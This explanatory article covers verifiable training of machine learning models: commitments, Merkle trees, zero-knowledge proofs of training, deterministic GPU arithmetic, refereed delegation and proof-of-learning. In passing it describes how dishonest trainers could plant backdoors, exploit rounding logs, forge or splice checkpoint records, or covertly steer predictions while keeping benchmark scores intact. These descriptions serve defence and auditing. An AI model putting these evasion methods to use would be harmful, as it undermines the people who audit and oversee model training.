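# Proving that a model was trained as prescribed: verifiable computation for gradient descent

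## What does it mean to prove that a training run was done correctly?

Verifiable training is the study of how one party can show another that a machine learning model was produced by a stated training procedure. The party that ran the training is called the trainer, or prover, and the party that checks the claim is the verifier, which usually has far less computing power. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) discusses verifiable training alongside verifiable testing, where a provider must back up a reported accuracy score, and verifiable inference, where it must show that an answer came from the model it named. Training is a much larger computation than either, and a customer or regulator normally sees only its final output, a file of numbers.

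### Training as a chain of steps

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent adjusts them a little at a time. At each step, the trainer takes a batch of examples and uses a loss function to measure how wrong the model's predictions are. The trainer then calculates how the loss changes as each weight changes (the gradient) and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A small multiplier, the learning rate, sets the size of the move.

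Suppose a model has one weight, w = 2, and predicts wx. It trains on one example, with x = 3 and the correct answer y = 5, and the loss is ½(wx − y)². The prediction is 6, so the error is 1 and the gradient is (wx − y)·x = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. Anyone who has the starting weight, x, y, the learning rate and the update rule will get the same result.

Large runs repeat this for billions of weights over many thousands of steps, and most optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into updates) also carry a memory from one step to the next. Adam, a very common one, keeps two running averages for every weight. So what passes along the chain is a state, made up of the weights and the optimiser's memory:

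state(t+1) = F(state(t), batch(t), seed(t))

F stands for one whole step: the forward pass that makes the predictions, the backward pass that computes the gradients, and the update. The seed supplies any randomness the step uses. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) write training in essentially this form and count the steps whose recorded next state differs from the one F gives. They call these steps faults, and an honest run has none.

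The claim to be proved is then that applying F exactly T times to these committed inputs produces these committed final weights. The chain must start at the declared initial state, every step must follow F and pass its output unchanged to the next, and the delivered weights must be the output of step T. A trainer could run T correct steps, then run one more and deliver the resulting model, and the record of the first T steps would still be valid. Liu and Sharma therefore check separately that the delivered checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, matches one in the record.

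### What the specification has to fix

The training specification should include everything that determines the run: architecture, initial weights, data and its order, loss, optimiser, hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the number of steps, random seeds, and number format. If it leaves an item open, the trainer can choose that item afterwards, and the claim is then only that some choice of it leads to these weights. The one-weight step shows what the trainer can do when each item is omitted.

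| Item left open | What the trainer does with the freedom | Weight instead of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Subtracts a constant 1 from every prediction | 2 |
| Initial weight | Starts at 25 | 4 |
| Data | Labels the example 1 instead of 5 | 0.5 |
| Order of the data | With a second example (x = 1, y = 1), takes it last or first | 1.63 or 1.69 |
| Loss | Drops the ½ | 1.4 |
| Optimiser and its memory | Uses momentum, with 0.9 of an earlier gradient of 1 left over | 1.61 |
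| Learning rate | Uses 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Number of steps | Repeats the step once | 1.67 |
| Random seed | Picks a seed for which dropout, a method that randomly blanks inputs, blanks this one | 2 |
| Number format | Stores the result in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format | 1.703125 |

Some of these look like small slips, but a trainer who can choose the initial weight can get any result they want. In this example, the new weight always equals 0.1 times the old one plus 1.5, so a trainer who wants 4 can start at 25. The step is computed correctly, but the claim is worthless. Large networks are much harder to invert, but the concern still applies. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a checkpoint-replay scheme in which the verifier first checks that the initial weights look random. That check is not available in fine-tuning, where the run starts from an existing model. The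 specification can name the starting model, but whatever that model contains carries over into the result unexamined.

Seeds raise a similar difficulty, since a trainer can try many and keep the one that gives the result they want. One remedy is to let the verifier generate the randomness. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues have the trainer commit to the randomness by default, but note that their protocols can be adapted to let the verifier supply it. Another remedy is for the trainer to verifiably fix the seed in advance, using a method that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) give in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*.

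F's code needs a limit too. If F could be any program, it could contain a finished model and insert it at the last step, ignoring the data. Liu and Sharma therefore bound the length of F's description, so that what the model learns has to come from the declared data.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for auditing rented training, uses a specification that a client could hand to a contractor. The client publishes the initial checkpoint, the dataset, the training policy, the number of steps, the set of weights that may change, and the metadata that a second party needs to repeat the run. This still does not determine the last digits of the result, because different accelerators add the same floating-point numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. A verifier must therefore either fix the arithmetic completely or accept results within some margin.

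### Commitments and Merkle trees

The trainer must not be able to change the specification or the data after the fact, but often will not want to publish them. It can meet both requirements by publishing a commitment, a short value that binds its author to some data without revealing the data. Commitments are usually built from a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string and for which nobody can in practice find two files with the same string.

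To commit to the initial weight 2, the trainer appends a long random string to it, hashes the result and publishes the hash. Without the random string, a verifier could discover the weight by hashing 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matched. To open the commitment, the trainer reveals the 2 and the random string, and the verifier checks that they produce the published hash. The trainer cannot later claim that the weight was 25, because it cannot find a string that gives 25 the same hash.

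A Merkle tree extends this to many items. With four training batches, the trainer hashes each one, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, then hashes those two results into a single root, and publishes only the root. To open batch 3, the trainer shows batch 3, the hash of batch 4, and the joint hash of batches 1 and 2. The verifier can then recompute the root and compare it with the published one. For about a million batches, the trainer needs to send only 20 hashes along with the opened batch, so a verifier can demand any one batch or checkpoint from a long run without receiving the rest. In the scheme of Su and colleagues, the provider commits to its whole record before anyone draws the random numbers that select the parts for audit, so it cannot fix only those parts.

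A commitment does not show that the data is real, however, because a trainer can commit to invented data just as easily. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly states an assumption that it finds across the literature on proofs of training: the dataset is authenticated, and the guarantee does not cover a provider who forges it.

### Completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge

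Garg and colleagues formally define what it means to prove that a training run was done correctly. A public learning algorithm takes data and randomness and outputs a model. The trainer commits to the data and the randomness, runs the algorithm, and outputs the model, a commitment to it, and a proof. The verifier sees the two commitments and the proof, and accepts or rejects. They call the proof a zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT), and it must satisfy three conditions.

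Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest trainer's proof. A trainer who computed 1.7 must pass, and Garg and colleagues, who call this property correctness, require that they pass with probability 1. Schemes that tolerate rounding differences between machines accept honest work with a slightly lower probability. Su and colleagues report that their test wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time under fixed training configurations.

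Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with a small, stated probability. For example, the verifier should reject a trainer who committed to the starting value 2, the example (3, 5) and the learning rate 0.1, but then delivers 1.5. With a zkPoT, a cheating trainer with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of success, in the cryptographic sense of "negligible". Other methods give much weaker guarantees. A verifier who recomputes one step in a hundred, chosen at random, will miss a single false step 99 times out of 100. Calling a method sound is therefore not very informative without giving the probability of error.

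It is also easy to prove something too weak. With the one-weight model, we can reach any final weight by choosing the right label y, so "some dataset produces this model" is true of every model and proving it is useless. *ZKBoost* (2026), a zkPoT for the decision-tree method XGBoost, therefore requires that a prover who outputs a valid proof must "know" a dataset from which the model follows. The commitment then ties the proof to a particular dataset.

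Zero-knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. In the one-weight run, the verifier could not tell whether the weight went from 2 to 1.7 or from 25 to 4. Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if a program called a simulator, which has neither the data nor the model, can produce commitments and a proof that nobody can efficiently distinguish from real ones. The verifier could run the simulator itself, so anything it can extract from the real commitments and proof it could also have produced without them.

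The specification itself stays public. In Garg and colleagues' formulation, the verifier receives the architecture, the number of steps, the learning rate and the batch size, which a company may regard as its most valuable secret. Liu and Sharma let the trainer publish only a hash of the training function. This keeps the function secret, but a verifier who has only the hash learns that one fixed function ran throughout, not what that function does.

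### Three settings

How much of this machinery a verifier needs depends on who wants the proof. The first case is a client who rents training from a provider. The client has the data, writes the specification and receives the weights, so there is little to hide from it, but it worries that the provider will do less than the specification requires. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuning service that skips part of the customer's data or uses different hyperparameters. Su and colleagues add stale updates, lower precision than agreed, and deliberate tampering such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. The client needs a check that detects small departures from the specification and costs much less than the training, since it rented to avoid the cost of hardware. The check doesn't need to keep secrets from the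 client, and Su and colleagues offer no data privacy during disputes.

An auditor may have no right to see the data or the model. Garg and colleagues imagine a lender that is accused of using an unfair credit model or handling personal data carelessly, and must show that it trained the model under the required constraints. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) mentions that such evidence could be useful under the EU AI Act. The proof must be zero-knowledge in this setting. Because the auditor cannot see the data or the model, somebody must also connect the committed dataset to the lender's actual records and the committed model to the one that decides on loans. For the second link, Garg and colleagues suggest a proof of inference against the same commitment.

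States that check each other's declarations face the hardest version of this problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers repeating declared workloads in a data centre that both sides trust. It acknowledges that this requires access to code that, in some futures, a government may guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. So the method must keep secrets from a capable adversary, and neither side will want it to rely on equipment that only the other side controls. Even a flawless proof covers only part of the problem, because it does not help find training runs that nobody declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for undeclared computation as separate from the checking of declared computation.

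### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Examining the delivered model is not enough to establish how it was trained, because different runs can produce the same weights. In the table above, a changed loss and a changed learning rate both give 1.4. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* raises the same problem for large models, where a trainer may be able to construct a second, "spoof" record that ends in exactly the same weights as the real run.

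Good performance does not prove that training was done correctly either. The weight 1.7 has a loss of 0.005 on the example, while 5/3 has a loss of zero. 5/3 would therefore score better on a benchmark, but it is the wrong result for this specification. A harmful change can also be hard to detect from scores. Su and colleagues built an attack that steers training towards chosen wrong predictions but hardly changes aggregate benchmark performance.

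Choi and colleagues offer a more specific test, which detects whether a given example was part of training by using the fact that models briefly overfit to examples they have just seen. Liu and Sharma rightly object that evidence that the declared data was used is not evidence that no other data was used. Some promises also concern the training procedure itself. Differentially private training, for example, clips each example's gradient and adds random noise so that no single record has much influence. No one can tell from an accuracy score whether the trainer took either step.

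### A correct run and a good model

A proof of training shows that the algorithm was followed, not that the model is good or safe. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a car that should stop at stop signs. The owner's intention is turned into a program that takes camera images as input and outputs an instruction to the brakes. Computational integrity means only that the output is the result of applying the program to the input. The program may still implement the intention poorly, and the images may be wrong.

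Training has the same gaps. A trainer can apply an unwise specification to a poisoned dataset without error, and even a perfect proof does not rule out a backdoor introduced through the declared data. Baker and colleagues make the corresponding point about treaties. Showing that a training run stayed under a limit on operations does not show that the limit addresses the danger. A proof of training does give later checks a fixed reference, since an evaluation or a further proof about the data can use the same commitments.

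### The families of method

Methods for supporting the claim differ in cost and in what the verifier has to trust.

- **Rerunning.** A second party repeats the training and compares results, and in refereed delegation a weak referee settles any disagreement between several such parties, provided that at least one is honest.
- **Checkpoint logs.** In proof-of-learning the trainer saves checkpoints and batch indices along the way, and the verifier replays chosen segments, which gives statistical rather than cryptographic assurance.
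- **Random spot checks.** The trainer commits to the whole record, and only then does chance decide which steps someone recomputes.
- **Cryptographic proofs of the steps.** The trainer expresses each step as equations over a finite field (a finite set of numbers with exact arithmetic) and proves that they hold, at a cost far above that of the training itself.
- **Proofs about the result.** The trainer leaves the steps aside and proves that the committed weights reach a stated value of the training objective on public test sequences, as in *zkLLMPoT* (2026).
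- **Attested hardware.** A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that signs a statement of which code it ran, carries out or supervises the training, and the verifier trusts the chip's maker.

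## Can a second party rerun the training and compare?

The most direct check on a training run is to repeat it from the same specification and compare the final weights. This works for any architecture and optimiser, and it needs no cryptography beyond a hash. But it takes as much computation as the original run, so a client who rented training for lack of hardware needs somebody else to do it, such as a second provider or an auditor with its own computers. Rounding can also differ between honest runs, and a single differing bit changes a hash completely, so a verifier who compared only hashes would reject honest trainers.

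### Why honest reruns differ

Computers store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. Around 10⁸, the numbers it can store are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸ again. As a result, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1.

Training consists largely of long sums. Each entry of a matrix product adds up hundreds or thousands of terms, and the gradient of a batch adds up the contributions of its examples. A graphics processor (GPU) divides such a sum among many threads and then combines their partial results. The division depends on the GPU's core count and cache sizes, and on which program the software picks for the operation. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*,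 trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Results were reproducible on each type but differed between types. According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), NVIDIA's documentation for its cuDNN library does not guarantee bitwise reproducibility across architectures.

Sometimes a GPU does not even reproduce its own result. Attention is the transformer operation that lets each token draw on others. In its fast version, many processors add their contributions to a shared gradient as soon as they finish, so the order of addition depends on timing. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports average maximum deviations in the gradient of 0.00024 to 0.00049 across ten runs of the same backward pass, depending on the type of attention.

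How much such differences matter depends on whether later steps shrink or amplify them. In the one-weight model, each step shrinks a difference between two starting weights to a tenth of its size. More generally, each step multiplies a small difference by about 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the difference. The one-weight model has h = 9 and η = 0.1, so the factor is 0.1. A large network also has directions in which the loss curves downwards, so h is negative and the factor exceeds 1. At a factor of 1.01, a difference grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps.

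In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how much training results differ between GPU vendors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit format on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, with identical starting states and batches. The losses differed from the first step. Over 200 steps, the median gap was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, with peaks of 13% and 20%. Low precision makes such differences worse. When they split the model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many predicted tokens changed in the 4-bit format as in a 16-bit format.

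If the verifier allows a margin for such differences, a dishonest trainer can hide changes inside it, so it is safer to remove them.

### Determinism on one kind of machine

Software vendors use "deterministic" and "reproducible" in several senses. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of its training software, distinguishes runs that follow the same trajectory because they share a seed from runs that are identical bit for bit. Even bit-for-bit identity may hold only on one machine, and an outsider's rerun may have to match the original on a different number or make of GPUs.

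Making results match on one kind of machine adds fairly little computing time, most of it in attention. FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation, has a deterministic mode in which processors add their contributions in a fixed order. Many processors sit idle while they wait, and Qiang and colleagues report that this reduces the backward pass's throughput by up to 37.9%. Their method, DASH, starts each processor on a different block of work, so that contributions to the same gradient arrive one after another and processors don't have to wait. On NVIDIA H800 GPUs, this made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times faster. A whole transformer block ran only about 5% faster on average, because attention's backward pass is only part of the work. Both gains are relative to the slow deterministic version, so they don't show that deterministic training is now as fast as nondeterministic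 training.

Deterministic training is still awkward to set up. Users following vLLM's *Reproducibility* must first uninstall FlashAttention-3, then fix the algorithm GPUs use to exchange data and turn off several other optimizations. The overall overhead can be small, though. In their comparison of existing systems, Rhyner and colleagues list it as 2% for the deterministic mode of NVIDIA's Megatron Core.

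Trainers also have their own reasons to make training reproducible bit for bit. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, working with engineers at ByteDance, compare training runs bit for bit to locate software bugs and hardware glitches that silently corrupt long runs. Verification is harder on different hardware, but a verifier who can rent the same number of the same GPU model and run the same software may therefore find that the trainer has already done most of the work needed for a rerun.

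### Logging the trainer's rounding choices

Differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits of a result, so Srivastava, Arora and Boneh have the trainer compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round the output of each layer to 32 bits, in both the forward and the backward pass. This removes the discrepancy in most cases, but fails when two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary.

Suppose the trainer and the auditor each round to the nearest whole number. If the trainer's GPU computes 2.499 and the auditor's computes 2.501, the trainer gets 2 and the auditor gets 3. To prevent this, the trainer records "down" in a log, and the auditor rounds down too. But always copying the trainer's direction would cause other mismatches. If the trainer computes 2.001 and the auditor 1.999, both round to 2, but an auditor who copied "down" would get 1. So the trainer logs a direction only when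 its value is close to a rounding boundary, such as 2.5, and logs "ignore" otherwise.

They tested the method on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, trained from scratch, and on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Every pairing of the three GPU types (A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti) produced identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. They attribute the increase to writing and reading the logs, and list the slowdown from higher-precision arithmetic as another limitation.

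Storage is the larger burden. Each log entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte, and after compression a training step needs 96 MB for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. The ResNet-50 run used 50,000 images in batches of 64 and made 100 passes through the data, which is about 78,000 steps. Its log would therefore take up roughly 7.5 TB, for a network whose weights take up less than 100 MB. The auditor would use almost none of this log, as it needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step. Rounding away a few more digits removed the need for any corrections in these tests, but nobody knows in advance whether this will hold for another model or GPU.

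The log also gives a dishonest trainer some control over the final model. Wherever the auditor would follow the log, the trainer can choose either rounding direction, so n such places let it pick from 2ⁿ different final models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little control to plant a chosen backdoor, since every candidate still comes from the agreed data and hyperparameters, and the candidates differ less than models trained with the data in another order. This is plausible, but the comparison is empirical and they leave the question open. Their argument also assumes that the auditor follows a logged direction only when its own value lies near the rounding boundary, since otherwise a false log could make it round 2.1 up to 3.

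### Fixing the order of the additions

RepOps, a software library from Gensyn, instead fixes the order of additions. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Verde* using matrix multiplication. Each entry of the result is a separate sum, so a GPU can compute the entries in parallel and in any order, but within each entry RepOps always adds the products from first to last. Every GPU that follows the same rounding standard then gets the same bits, and there is no log to store or manipulate.

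This leaves part of the GPU idle, and the slowdown varies a lot. Compared with ordinary PyTorch, training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer on an A100 with 40 GB of memory, but 374% longer on the smaller T4. DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter language model, took 258% longer on the T4 and 312% longer on the A100, because there is less work to do in parallel with small matrices. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama took 126% longer. All these tests used 32-bit arithmetic, and that version of RepOps worked on one GPU at a time.

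Gensyn has since used RepOps for a complete pretraining run. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs for about four weeks. To produce matching results on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and CPUs, RepOps had to do more than fix the order of addition. Some chips round once when computing a × b + c and others round twice, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so RepOps does that on every platform. It also computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, because different platforms otherwise draw different numbers from the same seed.

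The run was about five times slower than the same architecture in optimised 16-bit PyTorch on 48 GPUs, and 6.8 times slower on eight. The reproducible 16-bit version was 12.2 times slower on eight GPUs, which is why the team trained in 8-bit integers. Integer addition does not round, so the order of addition does not affect those matrix products, and the team could use the GPU's fast matrix units. The 67% figure from 2025 is much lower, but it was measured against 32-bit training, which is itself slow. The comparison with 16-bit PyTorch is closer to the slowdown a commercial trainer would face. The 8-bit model also ended with a training loss about 0.2 higher than the PyTorch version.

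In very low precision, a fixed order can also fail to produce identical results. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that Tensor Cores, the matrix units in NVIDIA GPUs, accumulate sums in ways specific to each implementation, so two chips can receive the same numbers in the same order and still return different bits. Rhyner and colleagues raise this objection to RepOps as described in 2025, which assumes consistent rounding.

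### Making the sums exact

CertiSum, the method of Rhyner and colleagues, avoids rounding inside the sums. It uses MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which every number is a small value such as 1.5 or 6 multiplied by a power of two shared by a block of 32 numbers. The products in a sum are therefore whole-number multiples of one tiny unit. If their absolute values add up to less than 2²⁴ units (about 16.8 million), every partial sum fits into the 24 binary digits of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. No addition then rounds, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the additions or the hardware vendor. The numbers in the example with 10⁸ were too large for this.

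On web text, 99.2% of the matrix-product outputs met the condition. CertiSum checks the condition with bounds computed from each row, such as its largest entry and its total, and recalculates exactly any outputs the bounds can't confirm. For attention and most weight gradients, the check rarely succeeds, so CertiSum skips it and uses exact arithmetic.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained for 200 steps ended with identical weights and optimiser states on an AMD MI350X and an NVIDIA GB200, whether it used one GPU or four. In a separate test, changing the number of GPUs or the division of work every 40 steps also left the result unchanged. For larger inputs, CertiSum took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than the same 4-bit training without exact sums, and no longer than ordinary 16-bit training. If this carries over to large clusters, it removes most of the overhead of reproducibility. But the tests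 stopped at four GPUs and 200 steps, and they cover only this 4-bit format.

The baselines in the table differ, so the slowdowns are not directly comparable.

| Method | Models | Hardware | Log per step | Training time relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | ResNet-50, GPT-2 | Three NVIDIA GPU types | 96 MB, 20 MB | 1.2–1.4× (trainer), 1.3–1.7× (auditor) |
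| RepOps, 32-bit (Arun and colleagues) | DistilBERT, Llama 1B and 8B | NVIDIA T4, A100 | None | 1.7–4.7× |
| RepOps, 8-bit (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61B parameters | 8–48 NVIDIA H100s | None | 5.2–6.8× |
| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | 8B–14B parameters | 1–4 AMD MI350Xs | None | 1.12–1.61× |

### Finding the step where two runs part

Once honest runs agree bit for bit, a mismatch means somebody departed from the specification, but it does not show who, and the client still cannot afford to rerun the training. Refereed delegation solves this problem with a weak referee. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed it for ordinary computer programs, and Arun and colleagues adapt it to neural networks. Srivastava and colleagues use a closely related method in which an auditor challenges a trainer.

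Suppose providers A and B each train a model for 1,024 steps. A is honest, but B follows the specification only until step 701, when it secretly doubles the learning rate. Each provider hashes its state after every step, builds a Merkle tree with these 1,024 hashes as leaves, and sends the root to the referee, who sees that the two roots differ.

In each round, both providers send the two hashes directly below the disputed node in the tree. The referee first checks that each provider's pair produces the hash that provider already committed to. If the left-hand hashes match, all the states beneath them match too, so the first difference is on the right; otherwise it is on the left.

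| Round | States under the left-hand hash | Match? | First difference lies in states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 513–768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 513–640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 641–704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 641–672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 673–688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 689–696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 697–700 | Yes | 701–704 |
| 9 | 701–702 | No | 701–702 |
| 10 | 701 | No | 701 |

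After ten rounds, the referee knows that A and B agree on state 700 and disagree on state 701. Each provider has sent 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes in total. A run of a million steps would need only 20 rounds. B cannot make up hashes along the way, because they would not match its root. In the protocol of Srivastava and colleagues, a trainer who refuses to open part of its tree in time also fails the audit.

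Hashing a large model after every step is slow. Arun and colleagues measured about 15 seconds for the weights and optimiser memory of an 8-billion-parameter model on an ordinary processor. Their protocol, Verde, therefore replaces strict halving with a coarser search. In the example, each provider could save a checkpoint every 32 steps during training and send all 32 hashes at once. The referee would see that state 672 matches and state 704 does not. Both providers would then rerun those 32 steps, about 3% of the run, and report a hash for each. With 20 checkpoints at each level, each provider repeats less than 6% of its training in a dispute of any length. With 100 checkpoints this falls to about 1%, but storage for the 8-billion-parameter model rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

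### From the step to a single operation

The referee could now rerun step 701, but for a large model this still requires receiving many gigabytes and having a GPU big enough to process them. Verde instead searches within the step. A training step is a fixed sequence of operators, such as matrix products and additions, that covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimiser update. For each operator, the providers record what it does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first operator where the providers' records differ.

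Suppose the one-weight model has w = 2 at state 700, and the batch is x = 3, y = 5. B claims to have used the agreed learning rate of 0.1.

| Operator | Output from A | Output from B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply w by x | 6 | 6 |
| Subtract y | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply by x | 3 | 3 |
| Multiply by the learning rate, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Subtract from w | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The providers first disagree at the fourth operator, where both report an input of 3. The referee obtains that input, checks it against the agreed hash, multiplies it by 0.1 and gets 0.3. This single multiplication shows that B cheated.

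B could lie in other ways. If it openly recorded a learning rate of 0.2, the referee could catch this by checking the specification. If it changed the label y from 5 to 1, the two records would contain different inputs, and the referee would ask for a Merkle path from the input to the committed data, which only A could supply. In Verde, the hash of each state is the root of a tree over these operator records, so B cannot use one set of records in the search for the step and another in the search for the operator.

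Arun and colleagues split the largest matrix products in a real transformer into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. They estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the client could act as referee. But the referee's arithmetic must match the providers' exactly, because an honest provider can fail the check if the referee's chip rounds differently.

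### What the verdict depends on

Refereed delegation needs only one honest provider, a much weaker requirement than an honest majority. But if every provider is dishonest, the referee accepts a false result, and if they all submit the same one, no dispute begins. The client therefore needs providers who are unlikely to collude or fail together. Two companies that rent machines in the same data centre may not qualify, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge.

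Someone must also have an incentive to challenge the trainer. If a rerun costs $1 million and one trainer in a hundred cheats, a challenger who is paid only for catching cheats needs a reward of $100 million per catch to break even, and the required reward rises as cheating becomes rarer. Paying for every rerun avoids this problem, but the second provider can then copy the first one's answer and collect the fee. Making both commit to their roots, with a secret random string mixed in, before either reveals one prevents copying, but the two can still collude. Arun and colleagues leave incentives to future work.

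In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the client calls an auditor when the model behaves suspiciously, which usually avoids a second training run. I doubt this protects much against a backdoor, because a good one has no noticeable effect until someone uses the trigger.

 

The trainer has to run reproducibly from the start, which slows training even if nobody challenges the result. With two full runs, the client pays for at least twice the computation, multiplied by that slowdown. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the cost of an ordinary run. At the 5.2-fold slowdown of the 1.61-billion-parameter model, it would be slightly more than ten times. With CertiSum's figures, it would be between 2.2 and 3.2 times the cost of ordinary 4-bit training.

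Finally, the challenger needs the data, the initial weights and the random seeds. A client who supplied the data may be willing to share them with a second provider, but a company that fine-tunes its own closed model may not be. Srivastava and colleagues note that in that case their scheme works only with auditors whom the trainer trusts with its weights. The dispute protocol does not hide what the parties compute, so a lender with confidential records or a government with a secret model has the same difficulty.

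### A public audit of a real run

Gensyn's 1.61-billion-parameter model is the most substantial use of these methods so far. The company trained it centrally, on a cluster rented from Google, but intends the audit to be decentralised. It published the dataset, the training code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step, along with software that lets anyone replay a step on their own machine.

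One machine can replay the work of 48 GPUs because the order of the training examples and the order in which gradients are added are both fixed in advance. The seed and the list of data files determine the sequence of examples, whatever the number of GPUs. The auditor's machine computes each GPU's share of the gradient in turn and adds the shares in the same order as the cluster did. At the measured speeds, a typical step would take one H100 about 15 minutes, and a laptop much longer. An auditor who picks a step between two checkpoints may first have to replay up to 99 earlier steps to obtain that step's starting state.

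The training side worked, although engineering problems split the run into seven segments. After each restart, the team checked the repeated steps against the earlier hashes. Hashing added about six seconds to a step that typically took 28. The outside audit is harder to judge because Donaghy and colleagues don't say how many steps other people have checked. Replaying all 80,957 steps would take about as much computation as the training did, and a trainer could have used undisclosed data in any step that nobody replays.

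Auditors also depend on Gensyn's software, since its RepOps library is proprietary. If the library contains an error, the trainer and every auditor will reproduce it identically. Arun and colleagues would like a blockchain program to referee disputes between strangers, but Ethereum's virtual machine has no native floating-point arithmetic, and they had not yet built a referee that runs there.

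## Can saved checkpoints prove that training took place?

A full rerun takes as much computation as the training, and it gives a clear answer only if honest runs agree bit for bit. Proof-of-learning relaxes both requirements. The trainer saves checkpoints during training, and the verifier reruns a few short segments between them and accepts small differences. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the scheme for settling disputes in which a thief and an owner both claim to have trained the same model, and for checking whether untrusted workers did their share of a company's training. The scheme is easy to adopt because it only adds logging to the training program. But within the same year, other researchers published forged logs that passed the check.

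### What the trainer logs and the verifier reruns

For every step, the trainer records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and the hyperparameters. It also saves the weights every k steps. It encrypts this log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and timestamps it, which stops a thief from copying the log or claiming to have been first. A trainer with private data can hold the examples back until the verifier asks for particular batches. The hashes prevent it from substituting different ones.

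The verifier first checks the initial weights. A new network normally starts from random numbers drawn from a known distribution, so the verifier uses a statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to check whether each layer fits that distribution. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the test detected very small amounts of training. One network failed it after an average of seven training steps and another after a single step, when both were barely better than guessing. If the run started from an existing model, the trainer must supply that model's own proof-of-learning, and the same applies to each earlier model until the chain reaches a random start.

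Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next. For each epoch (one pass through the data), it picks the Q largest movements. For each of these, it loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the k steps with the logged batches, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. It accepts the segment if the distance between the two sets of weights is at most a threshold, δ.

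The verifier reruns the largest updates to catch spliced training records. A thief could train a new model briefly from a proper random start, fine-tune the stolen model briefly, and join the two records. Every step would be genuine except for one jump where the records meet. In Jia and colleagues' set-up, rerunning one random step per epoch would find the jump with a probability of only 1 in 390. However, the jump was much larger than any genuine update, so rerunning the largest update in each epoch was enough to find it.

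### How much difference to allow

Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 dataset and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images, and each run made 200 passes of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. They scaled distances so that 1 is the average distance between two models with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and batches. Two such models are therefore about 1 apart, and δ must lie between the hardware noise and 1.

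Repeating a single training step of ResNet-20 changed the result by about 0.001. Repeating the whole run from the same start with the same batches produced a difference of 0.96, almost as large as the difference from an unrelated model, because of rounding noise alone. PyTorch's deterministic mode reduced this to 0.57, but it slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and did not help with ResNet-50. Without the later bit-for-bit methods of Srivastava and Gensyn, the verifier can only compare short segments. With one checkpoint per epoch, the difference stayed well below 1.

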